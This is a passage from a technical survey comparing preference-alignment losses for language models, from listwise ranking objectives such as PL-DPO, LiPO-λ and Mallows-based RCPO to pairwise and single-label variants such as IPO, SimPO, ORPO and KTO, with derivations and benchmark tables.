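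Zhao and colleagues argue that this objective suits lists better than DPO's. A pair is in the right order exactly when its DPO loss is below log 2, but an average loss below log 2 doesn't guarantee that a whole list is in order, whereas maximum NDCG does. However, the all-pairs loss offers a similar guarantee. If the losses in a list add up to less than log 2, every pair must be in the right order, since one wrong pair would contribute at least log 2.

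Their experiments also suggest that PPA's success does not come from approximating NDCG closely. In an earlier version of the paper, *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024), lower temperatures brought the substitute closer to the true metric, but the trained models tended to get worse. The paper suggests that a closer substitute has more flat regions, where the gradient vanishes, and separates good answers with similar labels too sharply.

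*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) introduces a related method, DRPO, which makes sorting smooth by replacing each swap of neighbouring answers with a partial swap. DRPO also replaces the implicit reward with a length-averaged score like PRO's, adjusted to make better answers lead worse ones by a margin.

### How the losses compare in other experiments

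Both groups also trained with the older losses, so their results test LiPO-λ in the hands of researchers who were promoting other methods. Zhou and colleagues used Qwen1.5 models and lists of eight answers based on HH-RLHF. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B, with eight answers per prompt scored by the reward model ArmoRM. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4 models. The first two rows compare against the dataset's preferred answer, and the last two compare against the fine-tuned model.

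| Model | One pair | All pairs | PL-DPO | LiPO-λ | NDCG method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 28.26 | 33.90 | 35.65 | 35.59 | 42.80 (DRPO) |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 47.60 | 56.15 | 55.09 | 62.95 | 69.08 (DRPO) |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 57.95 | 57.23 | 57.05 | 58.72 | 61.64 (PPA) |
| Mistral-7B | 74.75 | 82.79 | 83.46 | 86.13 | 87.54 (PPA) |

DRPO's lead comes partly from how it scores answers. When Zhou and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model with DRPO's NDCG loss but the ordinary implicit reward, the win rate was 38.30%. A reward model scored that version's answers higher than the dataset's in 53.91% of cases, almost the same as LiPO-λ's 53.71%.

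PPA's advantage over LiPO-λ is also uncertain. When Zhao and colleagues averaged four evaluations on Mistral-7B, PPA led by only 80.85 to 80.71. The value of β mattered more than the choice between these losses. With a pairwise reward model as the judge, PPA beat the all-pairs loss by 83.13% to 79.22% at β = 0.1, but the all-pairs loss won by 85.34% to 84.98% at β = 0.05.

Answer length may explain some of the GPT-4 results for Mistral-7B. PPA's answers were 35% longer than the fine-tuned model's, LiPO-λ's were 38% longer, and the all-pairs model's were 27% longer. The test did not adjust for length, and the four methods with the longest answers also had the four highest win rates.

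Zhou and colleagues did use a length-adjusted score in a separate test on Mistral-7B. LiPO-λ reached 25.3%, DRPO 26.5% and pairwise DPO 15.1%. They didn't include the all-pairs loss in that test, so the gap between DPO and LiPO-λ could come from the extra answers, the weights or both.

The evidence that longer lists help is fairly consistent. These are the win rates for Qwen2-0.5B at β = 0.1, judged by the pairwise reward model.

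| Answers per list | All pairs | PL-DPO | LiPO-λ | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.75 | 60.14 | 60.85 | 61.94 |
| 4 | 63.26 | 63.57 | 61.10 | 62.91 |
| 6 | 63.03 | 62.78 | 62.09 | 64.02 |
| 8 | 63.82 | 63.03 | 62.30 | 64.25 |

For the all-pairs loss and PL-DPO, most of the gain came from moving from two answers to four, while LiPO-λ and PPA improved at every step. Longer lists also meant more answers to train on. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in about 3.5 hours with one pair per prompt and around 12 hours with eight answers, whichever loss they used. The gain therefore reflects extra data and computation as well as any benefit from ranking answers together.

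All pairs and PL-DPO are the same loss when a list has two answers, so the 0.6-point difference between their results in the first row gives a rough idea of the noise. With eight answers they differ by 0.8 points, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer either.

In the other results too, modelling the whole order brought no consistent benefit over splitting it into pairs. Excluding MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, the three groups ran nine tests of all three losses with a language model as the judge. PL-DPO beat the all-pairs loss in four and lost to it in five, always by less than two points.

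LiPO-λ beat the all-pairs loss in all nine tests, by between 1.0 and 6.8 points. But when Zhao and colleagues used two reward models as judges, the all-pairs loss beat LiPO-λ on Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B. The weights probably help a little, though how much depends on the judge.

PL-DPO's failure to outperform the other losses doesn't contradict the theory that favours it. For lists of eight nearly equal answers, its theoretical advantage is equivalent to only about 13% more data, which would be easy to miss in experiments this noisy. That advantage also depends on rankings varying as the Plackett-Luce model predicts, but in eight of the nine tests a reward model fixed the order. The ninth, the OpenAssistant test, used human rankings but was too small to distinguish the losses. The largest policy tested had 11 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the losses compare on much larger models.

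## Ties, wrong rankings and other models of choice

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that all judges share the same rewards and that their rankings differ only by chance. It has no outcome for a tie. It also assumes Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives, so a third answer should not change the odds between two others. Researchers have tried dropping these assumptions, which usually requires an extra setting or more computation.

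### Two near-copies in one list

Suppose labellers are evenly split between answers A and B, and a developer adds A′, which differs from A by one word. Labellers who prefer B to A also prefer B to A′, so B comes first half the time, while A and A′ come first a quarter of the time each. The odds of B rather than A being ranked first rise from 1:1 to 2:1, although no labeller's preference between A and B has changed. With equal rewards, the Plackett-Luce model would give each of the three answers a one-third chance of coming first.

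With enough such rankings, the losses settle on different rewards.

| Loss | Fitted reward of B minus that of A |
|---|---|
| One-winner | 0.69 |
| PL-DPO | −0.25 |
| All pairs | 0 |

The one-winner loss overrates B because B needs half of the softmax total, so exp(g_B) must equal the sum of the two copies' terms. PL-DPO underrates B because whenever B loses the first choice to one copy, it also loses the second choice to the other, and these are modelled as two separate defeats. Only the all-pairs loss rates B correctly, since B beats each copy in exactly half the rankings. The errors in probability are large. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.69 makes B about 1,000 times as probable relative to A as it was under the reference policy.

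*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes the wider family of models that includes Plackett-Luce. Each answer has a utility equal to its reward plus random noise, and people rank answers by utility. Independent noise from a Gumbel distribution gives the softmax formula. Near-copies break the independence, because someone who likes an answer more than average will like a near-copy of it more than average too. The nested logit and probit models allow correlated noise, but Tang and Feng didn't test either on language models. Nested logit needs someone to group the similar answers, and probit has no simple formula for the probability of a choice. Removing near-duplicates before labelling is easier than using either model.

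### Adding ties to the pairwise loss

Developers often discard pairs of answers that are similar in quality, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3. LiPO-λ keeps such pairs and gives them little weight, but it still requires one answer to be marked as better. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead treats a tie as a third possible outcome and replaces the Bradley-Terry model with one of two older extensions of it. Let d be the implicit reward of the first answer minus that of the second.

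In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α:

P(first wins) = σ(d − α)

P(tie) = (exp(2α) − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α)

In the Davidson model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(first wins) = 1 / [1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2)]

P(tie) = 2ν exp(−d/2) · P(first wins)

Davidson's model keeps the Bradley-Terry odds of one answer winning rather than the other, but Rao and Kupper's does not. Rao and Kupper's model reduces to Bradley-Terry when α is zero, as Davidson's does when ν is zero. Chen and colleagues set α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that equally good answers tie half the time in both models.

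| d | Bradley-Terry win | Rao-Kupper win | Rao-Kupper tie | Davidson win | Davidson tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.21 |

The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded outcome. A recorded win pushes the two scores apart, as in DPO, and a recorded tie pulls them together. At d = 2, the pull from a tie is 0.67 under Rao-Kupper and 0.23 under Davidson.

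For their translation tests, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used a DPO model's implicit rewards to find about 14,000 near-ties.

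Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better answer marked as the winner, made translations and summaries worse. It also kept the policy closer to the reference, as measured by KL divergence. Training with either tie model worked about as well as training with DPO on clear pairs alone, but with a lower KL divergence.

The reason may lie in the formula for the optimal policy. If people prefer the first answer with probability p, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first answer over the second by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). For a true tie, p is one half and the factor is 1. Each tied pair therefore trains the policy to keep the reference policy's odds, and half of the translation pairs were ties.

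The implicit rewards on unseen translation pairs show the same effect. These are the average differences at β = 0.1, with standard deviations.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, with ties | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, with ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, with ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

A model trained with DPO on pairs with a clear winner strongly favours one of two equally good translations almost every time. Its average reward margin on ties is near zero only because large errors in both directions cancel.

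Dropping the no-ties assumption adds one setting and almost no computation, but it requires data with ties. Chen and colleagues found no substantial preference dataset in which people had marked ties, so their evidence comes from metric scores and model rewards. Their losses also apply only to pairs.

### When the recorded ranking may be wrong

A labeller's slip or a reward model's error can put a bad answer at the top of a list. Wu and colleagues take the prompt and answers as given and treat the recorded order as uncertain. They consider every distribution over rankings that leaves at least 1 − ρ of the probability on the recorded one, and train on the distribution with the highest average loss. That worst case puts the remaining ρ on the ranking that the policy finds least probable:

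L_robust = (1 − ρ) · L_PL(recorded ranking) + ρ · L_PL(least probable ranking)

Finding the worst case only requires sorting the scores from lowest to highest. In the earlier list, where A, B and C have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the worst case is C, A, B. Its loss is 2.34, against 1.44 for the recorded ranking, so the robust loss at ρ = 0.05 is 1.49.

The added term pulls the scores together. With two answers, the loss is lowest when the preferred answer's score is higher by log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.94 at ρ = 0.05. The ordinary loss on a single ranking has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow. The pairwise method IPO also addresses this problem.

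For log-linear policies and fixed lists, the robust loss is convex, like PL-DPO's. Wu and colleagues prove that training can get within ε of the lowest loss with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². If the policy generates the lists during training, the loss is no longer convex, and they prove only that training approaches a stationary point, which may not be the best policy.

To test the method, they corrupted rankings of four answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They either swapped the two neighbouring answers with the closest scores or moved a lower answer to first place. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B then ordered unseen answers, measured by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

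| Training rankings | Pairwise DPO | PL-DPO | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% with a near-tie swapped | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| All with a near-tie swapped | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 40% with a wrong winner | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| All with a wrong winner | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With ρ set to 0.05, the robust loss beat PL-DPO in every test with corrupted rankings, both for this model and for Qwen3-0.6B. Most gains were small, and both models did slightly worse than with PL-DPO on clean rankings. At 0.10, the robust loss beat PL-DPO in only one of the eight corrupted tests, so the choice of ρ matters more than the computation needed for sorting.

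Wu and colleagues also tried lists of answers that the policy generated and a reward model ranked. With four answers per list, raising ρ from 0 to 0.05 increased the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's from 23.8% to 28.9%. With two answers per list, the share rose from 25.0% to 27.7%, so part of the benefit does not depend on longer lists.

### Mallows models and RCPO

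DPO's substitution works for any model in which the probability of a choice depends only on the answers' rewards. Tang and Feng call the resulting family ranked choice preference optimisation (RCPO). It includes PL-DPO, the one-winner loss and versions in which the labeller ranks only the best k answers. Their main addition uses a Mallows model, in which a ranking is less probable the further it is from a central ranking.

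Most Mallows models require a sum over all rankings to find the probability of one choice. Tang and Feng use a measure of distance called the reverse major index, which gives a simple formula:

P(y is chosen from K answers) = φᵈ / (1 + φ + … + φᴷ⁻¹)

Here d is the number of answers in the list that the central ranking places above y, and φ, between 0 and 1, sets the noise. At φ = 0.5, three answers are chosen with probabilities 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. In a pair at the same φ, the better answer wins with probability 0.67, however much better it is.

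Choices in this model thus don't depend on the size of reward differences. The model also drops independence of irrelevant alternatives, since putting a third answer between two others changes their odds from 2:1 to 4:1. Dropping independence doesn't help with near-copies, because fitting an even split among labellers between A and B requires φ = 1, which makes every answer in a longer list equally likely.

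The exact loss counts the losers that score above the winner. Like NDCG, a count has no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace each step with a logistic curve:

L = −E[ log φ(x) · Σ_l σ(g_l − g_w) ]

The Mallows method estimates φ(x) from the model's uncertainty and gives more weight to prompts where the model is more certain. The gradient for each pair is proportional to σ(g_l − g_w) · σ(g_w − g_l), which is largest when the scores are close. If the recorded winner scores 5 below the loser, this product is 0.007, while DPO's weight is 0.993. Labels that strongly contradict the policy therefore have little effect under the Mallows loss, but a policy that is badly wrong is also slow to improve.

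Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on lists of five answers that a reward model had ranked. The table shows win rates as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, with the first column adjusted for answer length.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 41.24 | 40.24 | 32.6 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top two | 33.02 | 38.47 | 29.6 |
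| One-winner | 41.33 | 48.08 | 35.6 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 40.12 | 47.69 | 35.8 |
| Mallows, best against worst | 39.33 | 48.71 | 36.5 |
| Mallows, top two | 41.95 | 53.01 | 37.2 |

The Mallows loss on the top two answers beat DPO by 12.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, but by only 0.7 after adjusting for length, so much of its lead seems to come from longer answers. With the adjustment, DPO led 58.0 to 55.6 on Gemma-2-9B, and the Mallows loss led 29.6 to 23.3 on Mistral-7B.

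Ranking more than the top two answers brought no clear gain, and the unadjusted AlpacaEval score fell to 51.08 when all five were ranked. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker answers is harder to judge and adds noise. Training time depended on the number of answers and was nearly the same for Mallows and Plackett-Luce.

### Ranked f-divergence optimisation

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) drops the softmax model of choice. Its method, f-RPO, keeps the implicit reward and requires only that some underlying quality orders the answers. It uses each ranking to build two distributions, one of answers in the role of the preferred answer and one of answers in the role of the worse alternative. Training then estimates an f-divergence, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are, using the implicit reward as the measuring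 function.

Let bₖ be the weight of place k in the preferred distribution and aₖ its weight in the other. In a list of three, Haldar and colleagues' weights are b = (0.67, 0.33, 0) and a = (0, 0.22, 0.78). The two versions that worked best have these losses:

Total variation: L = −½ · E[ Σₖ (bₖ − aₖ) · σ(gₖ) ]

Reverse KL: L = E[ Σₖ (bₖ · exp(−gₖ) + aₖ · gₖ) ]

Unlike PL-DPO, which compares scores within a list, both losses sum a separate term for each answer. The absolute level of a score therefore matters, and the β log Z(x) terms no longer cancel.

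Haldar and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, a better answer never has a lower implicit reward than a worse one, though the two can be equal. Under reverse KL, the ideal score is the log of the ratio of how often an answer appears as preferred to how often it appears as the alternative. Under total variation, the ideal score depends only on whether that ratio is above or below one, so the optimum separates good answers from bad but does not rank the answers within either group. The result also requires that the policy can reach the ideal score for every answer at once while its probabilities add up to one.

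They used five ranked answers per prompt to train base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini chose the trained model's answer over the base model's.

| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-DPO | 56.50 | 51.30 | 68.91 | 48.57 |
| Mallows (RCPO) | 58.80 | 61.73 | 83.16 | 50.80 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.10 | 69.13 | 88.26 | 51.18 |
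| f-RPO, total variation | 81.24 | 65.84 | 94.84 | 55.27 |

Both versions won on all four models, and the Mallows loss beat PL-DPO each time in tests run by a rival group. However, these win rates are not adjusted for length, and that adjustment removed most of RCPO's lead over DPO. PL-DPO also scored below the untrained model on Llama 8B, which suggests that the set-up suited it badly.

The method still assumes one scale of quality and no ties. Haldar and colleagues kept only rankings whose neighbouring answers had clearly different reward scores, so the experiments don't show how it handles answers with similar scores.

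### Groups of people who disagree

If half the labellers prefer short answers and half prefer detailed ones, a single reward treats their disagreement as noise and rates both kinds equally. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, fit a separate Plackett-Luce model to each of several groups without knowing who belongs to which. For k groups with shares α_c, the probability of a ranking is

P(ranking) = Σ_c α_c · P_c(ranking)

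Each P_c is the PL-DPO probability under that group's own policy, which is the shared base model plus a small LoRA adapter. Training alternates between estimating how likely each ranking is to come from each group and training every adapter on all rankings, weighted by those estimates. If two groups are equally large and a ranking has probability 0.236 under the first group's policy and 0.097 under the second's, the first group's adapter receives 71% of that ranking's weight.

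Short rankings may not reveal what each group of people prefers. Suppose half the people rank four answers A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only three of the answers, the results are the same as if half preferred the order A, B, D, C and half preferred B, A, C, D. More generally, Li and colleagues show that rankings of fewer than 2k answers cannot distinguish some mixtures of k groups. Two groups therefore require rankings of at least four answers, and pairs are never enough for two or more groups.

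As a remedy, Li and colleagues have the base model write more answers, which they place, unranked, below the originals. A check with trained ranking models supported this placement for 81% of the added answers. They prove that the groups become identifiable with enough added answers, but the proof covers rankings in which any answer can reach the top places, whereas the training data always puts the added answers last. No labeller has judged these answers and their placement is assumed, so they provide no new evidence about who disagrees with whom.

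Longer lists and several adapters are expensive, since each group's policy has to score every answer. MoPLEx runs the full calculation only for a few randomly chosen anchor answers. For each anchor y₀, it also computes the gradient of the score with respect to the input embeddings h, the vectors that represent the text inside the network. It then estimates another answer's score as

g(y) ≈ g(y₀) + ∇g(y₀) · (h(y) − h(y₀))

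and averages the estimates from all anchors. The estimated scores enter the ranking probability, but training sends gradients only through the exact ones. Li and colleagues report an error below 5%, but this is the average squared relative error. For the most distant answers they tested, it corresponds to a typical error of about 20% in the score.

The approximation still worked about as well as the full calculation. With Qwen3-0.6B on UltraFeedback, its ranking accuracy was 75.0% against 75.6%, and it used half the GPU memory. The "groups" in this test were four scoring criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and Li and colleagues selected prompts on which the criteria disagreed.

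| Method | Rankings assigned to the right group | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 58.2% |
| Best earlier pairwise mixture | 27.2% | 60.6% |
| MoPLEx with one group | – | 65.5% |
| MoPLEx without added answers | – | 70.7% |
| MoPLEx with pairs in place of rankings | – | 71.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% |

The earlier mixtures did little better than guessing among four groups. Modelling separate groups brought the largest gain, 9.5 points. Using whole rankings instead of pairs added 3.4 points. On data from 12 simulated user profiles, MoPLEx ordered 76.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.7% for DPO.

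Without a shared reward, developers have several policies instead of one. They have to choose the number of groups before training, and they need a ranking from each new user, or other information about them, to decide which adapter to use.

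## Variants for pairs and single labels: IPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO

The pairwise DPO loss scores two answers, one of which is labelled as better, and applies a logistic loss to the difference between their scores. Many variants keep this structure and replace one of its parts.

| Part | Pairwise DPO | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Function of the score difference | Logistic loss | IPO: squared distance from a fixed gap |
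| Score | Log-ratio to the reference policy | SimPO: mean log-probability per token |
| Score | Log-ratio to the reference policy | ORPO: log-odds of the average token probability |
| Label | One answer beats another | KTO: one answer is good or bad |

The division is not exact, because SimPO also adds a margin, ORPO adds a supervised loss, and KTO changes both the function and the label.

### IPO and the fixed gap

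Let Δ be the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, so that DPO's loss for a pair is −log σ(βΔ). This loss always falls as Δ grows. If some people choose the other answer, their labels add a loss that rises with Δ, and the average loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. If everyone chooses the same answer, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite, and the optimal policy gives the rejected answer zero probability whatever the value of β. Most datasets label each pair only once, so every pair looks unanimous.

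Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to fix this. They argued that a separately trained reward model acts as a regulariser in RLHF, and that DPO loses this protection by removing the reward model, according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

IPO's derivation starts from a more general objective:

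maximise E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the fixed distribution μ that generated the dataset's answers, Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and τ plays the same role as β. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives DPO's optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds. With that choice, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q instead, so a win rate contributes at most 1.

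The rest takes four steps.

1. Let w(y) be the average probability that y beats an answer from μ. It takes the place of the reward in the usual closed-form solution, so π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/τ).
2. Taking logarithms and subtracting one answer from another removes the partition function. The ideal gap between the log-ratios of y and y′ is (w(y) − w(y′))/τ.
3. A squared loss can train the policy towards this gap, but nobody knows w. If both answers were drawn independently from μ, a single label is enough: replacing w(y) − w(y′) with 1 when y wins and 0 when it loses changes the average loss only by a constant.
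4. Each label counts in both orders. With the winner first, the target is 1/τ, and with the loser first it is 0. Averaging the two squared losses gives a single square centred halfway between, plus a constant.

The result is

L_IPO = E[ (Δ − 1/(2τ))² ]

When Δ exceeds the target, the gradient reverses and reduces Δ. SLiC's hinge loss also stops widening the gap between the two answers once it reaches a fixed size, but it does not narrow the gap again. The table shows where Δ settles if many people judge the same pair.

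| Share who prefer the first answer | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

IPO also works without a Bradley-Terry reward. For example, A may always beat B, B always beat C, and C always beat A. If μ gives all three equal probability, they have the same average win rate, so IPO's ideal policy keeps the reference policy's probabilities.

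*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's fixed gap limits only the ratio between two answers, not the distance of the policy from its reference. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −50 for the preferred answer and −40 for the rejected one. If training moves them to −80 and −75, Δ is exactly 5 and the loss at τ = 0.1 is zero, although both answers have become far less likely. DPO allows the same fall, and a variant called DPO-Positive penalises it.

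*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference policy's log-probability for the rejected answer exceeds that for the preferred answer by more than 1/(2τ). In this example the gap is 10 and IPO reduces it by only 5, so the rejected answer remains about 150 times as probable as the preferred one.

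The target can differ between pairs. Distilled DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses as a baseline, keeps the squared loss but sets the target to the difference between the two answers' ratings. If the ratings are reliable, a pair whose answers are close in quality gets a small target gap.

### SimPO and the mean log-probability

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object to DPO's score. A model writes text according to its own probabilities, but DPO trains the ratio of those probabilities to a reference. On their training data, among the pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ordered correctly, almost half had a higher mean log-probability for the rejected answer. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) trains the mean log-probability directly:

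s(y) = (β/|y|) · log π_θ(y | x)

L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( s(y_w) − s(y_l) − γ ) ]

SimPO multiplies PRO's length-averaged score by β and subtracts a margin γ from the difference between the preferred and rejected scores. Suppose the preferred answer has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −20, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −40. Their mean log-probabilities per token are −1.0 and −0.8. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the scores are −2.0 and −1.6, and the loss is 1.62. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.91.

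SimPO's margin γ delays the weakening of the gradient, so a pair whose scores differ by exactly γ gets the weight that DPO gives to a tie. Unlike IPO's target, the margin does not set a stopping point. Meng and colleagues found that as γ increased, the model ordered held-out pairs more accurately, but its win rate rose and then fell.

In SimPO, dividing by length matters more than the margin. On a Mistral 7B model, SimPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score was 21.5%. Removing the margin lowered the score to 16.8%, while removing the division by length lowered it to 11.9% and led the model to write long, repetitive text.

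SimPO needs no reference policy. On eight H100 GPUs, this reduced run time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can use as little memory if its code runs the reference policy separately. The difference in run time also shrinks if developers store the reference log-probabilities and reuse them in several training runs.

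Like PRO, SimPO loses the link to the KL-penalised objective. Omitting the reference model amounts to using a uniform one, and a KL penalty towards a uniform policy would reward randomness, including random strings, whereas DPO's reference represents fluent text.

SimPO therefore depends on its starting model and on small updates to keep the text sensible. Meng and colleagues measured a fairly small divergence from the starting model, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied training data and the model's resistance to forgetting. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

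### ORPO and the odds ratio

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) goes further and combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Let p(y) = exp((1/|y|) · log π_θ(y | x)), which is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The odds of an answer are p(y)/(1 − p(y)), and the loss, as *RainbowPO* (2024) writes it, is

L_ORPO = −E[ log p(y_w) + λ · log σ( log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l) ) ]

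The first term is supervised training on the preferred answer, and λ weights the comparison. The preferred answer in the SimPO example has p = 0.37 and the rejected one has p = 0.45, so their log-odds are −0.54 and −0.20. With λ = 1, the comparison adds 0.88 to the loss and the supervised term adds 1.0.

*ORPO* (2024) argues that odds suit this combination better than probabilities because they lower the rejected answer's probability less. If the two values of p are 0.8 and 0.5, the log of their ratio is 0.47, but the difference in log-odds is 1.39. The odds version therefore reaches a low loss before training has made the rejected answer's tokens very unlikely. This matters when the model has not yet adapted to the kind of text in the dataset.

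ORPO trains a base model into a finished one in a single run, without a reference policy or a separate supervised stage. However, skipping the supervised stage makes the results considerably worse. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, using Llama 3.1 8B and the UltraFeedback dataset. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

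| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.7% |
| ORPO from the base model, in one stage | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then ORPO with its supervised term | 13.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then ORPO without its supervised term | 24.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 23.4% |

Algebra suggests why the supervised term adds so little. Writing p_w and p_l for the two values of p, ORPO's comparison term equals

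−log p_w − log(1 − p_l) + log[ p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w) ]

so it already contains the supervised loss, −log p_w. ORPO works about as well as DPO here once it becomes a second stage, but developers then save only the reference policy, as with SimPO.

### KTO and single labels

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs. Each answer carries one label, good or bad, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Write u for the answer's log-ratio, log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). In the form given by *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), the loss for one answer is

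Good answer: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(u − z₀))]

Bad answer: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − u))]

Training raises u for good answers and lowers it for bad ones. The reference point z₀ determines what counts as a gain. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) gives it as the KL divergence between the policy and its reference, averaged over the prompts in the dataset.

The KL divergence is a natural choice because KTO has no second answer whose reward could cancel β log Z(x). The divergence on a prompt is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers, which contains the same constant. For an optimal policy, subtracting it from u and multiplying by β gives

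β(u − KL) = r(x, y) − the average reward of the policy's own answers to x

and Z(x) is gone. KTO would achieve this exactly if z₀ were calculated for each prompt. With one value for all prompts, the constant cancels only on average, and some good answers count as losses because their prompt has a high baseline.

Suppose β = 0.1, z₀ = 5 and an answer has u = 8. Then u is 3 above the reference point, and σ(0.1 × 3) ≈ 0.57. With equal weights of 1, the loss is 0.43 if the answer is labelled good and 0.57 if it is labelled bad.

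KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. The sigmoid imitates their value function, which flattens as gains or losses grow. With z₀ held constant, the gradient is largest for answers near the reference point and small for those far from it. KTO therefore tolerates some wrong labels but corrects large errors slowly, as the Mallows loss does.

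*SLIME* (2026) describes how the weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of labels. For example, with 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones, setting λ_D to ten times λ_U gives both groups equal total weight.

KTO can also use paired data by labelling each winner good and each loser bad, but this discards the comparison between them. If both answers are excellent, the slightly worse one is still labelled bad.

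### Which changes work for ranked lists

SimPO's score can replace the implicit reward in the Plackett-Luce loss, as PRO's similar score does. To keep the margin, developers can add γ at each stage to the score of every answer the chosen one has to beat. ORPO's log-odds fit into the same formula, with the supervised term applied to the top answer. KTO fits poorly, because a ranking has no cut-off between good and bad answers, and adding one would discard the order of the answers on each side of it.

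IPO's squared loss extends to lists by summing over pairs. With hₖ for the log-ratio of the answer in place k, it becomes

L = E[ Σ_{i < j} ( hᵢ − hⱼ − 1/(2τ) )² ]

No list of three or more answers can meet all these targets. At τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5 between the first and second answers, between the second and third, and between the first and third. The best compromise spaces the answers evenly, with neighbours 1/(Kτ) apart. For three answers, neighbours are 3.3 apart and the outer two are 6.7 apart.

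This spacing agrees with IPO's derivation. If w is estimated from a single ranking, with each answer counted as tied with itself, neighbouring places differ by 1/K in win rate. The list loss also has a finite minimum even when each list is ranked only once, whereas PL-DPO can keep pushing the scores apart. If answers have ratings, replacing 1/(2τ) with rating differences, as in Distilled DPO, gives targets that add up correctly, so scores free to take any value could meet all of them at once.

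### Controlled comparisons

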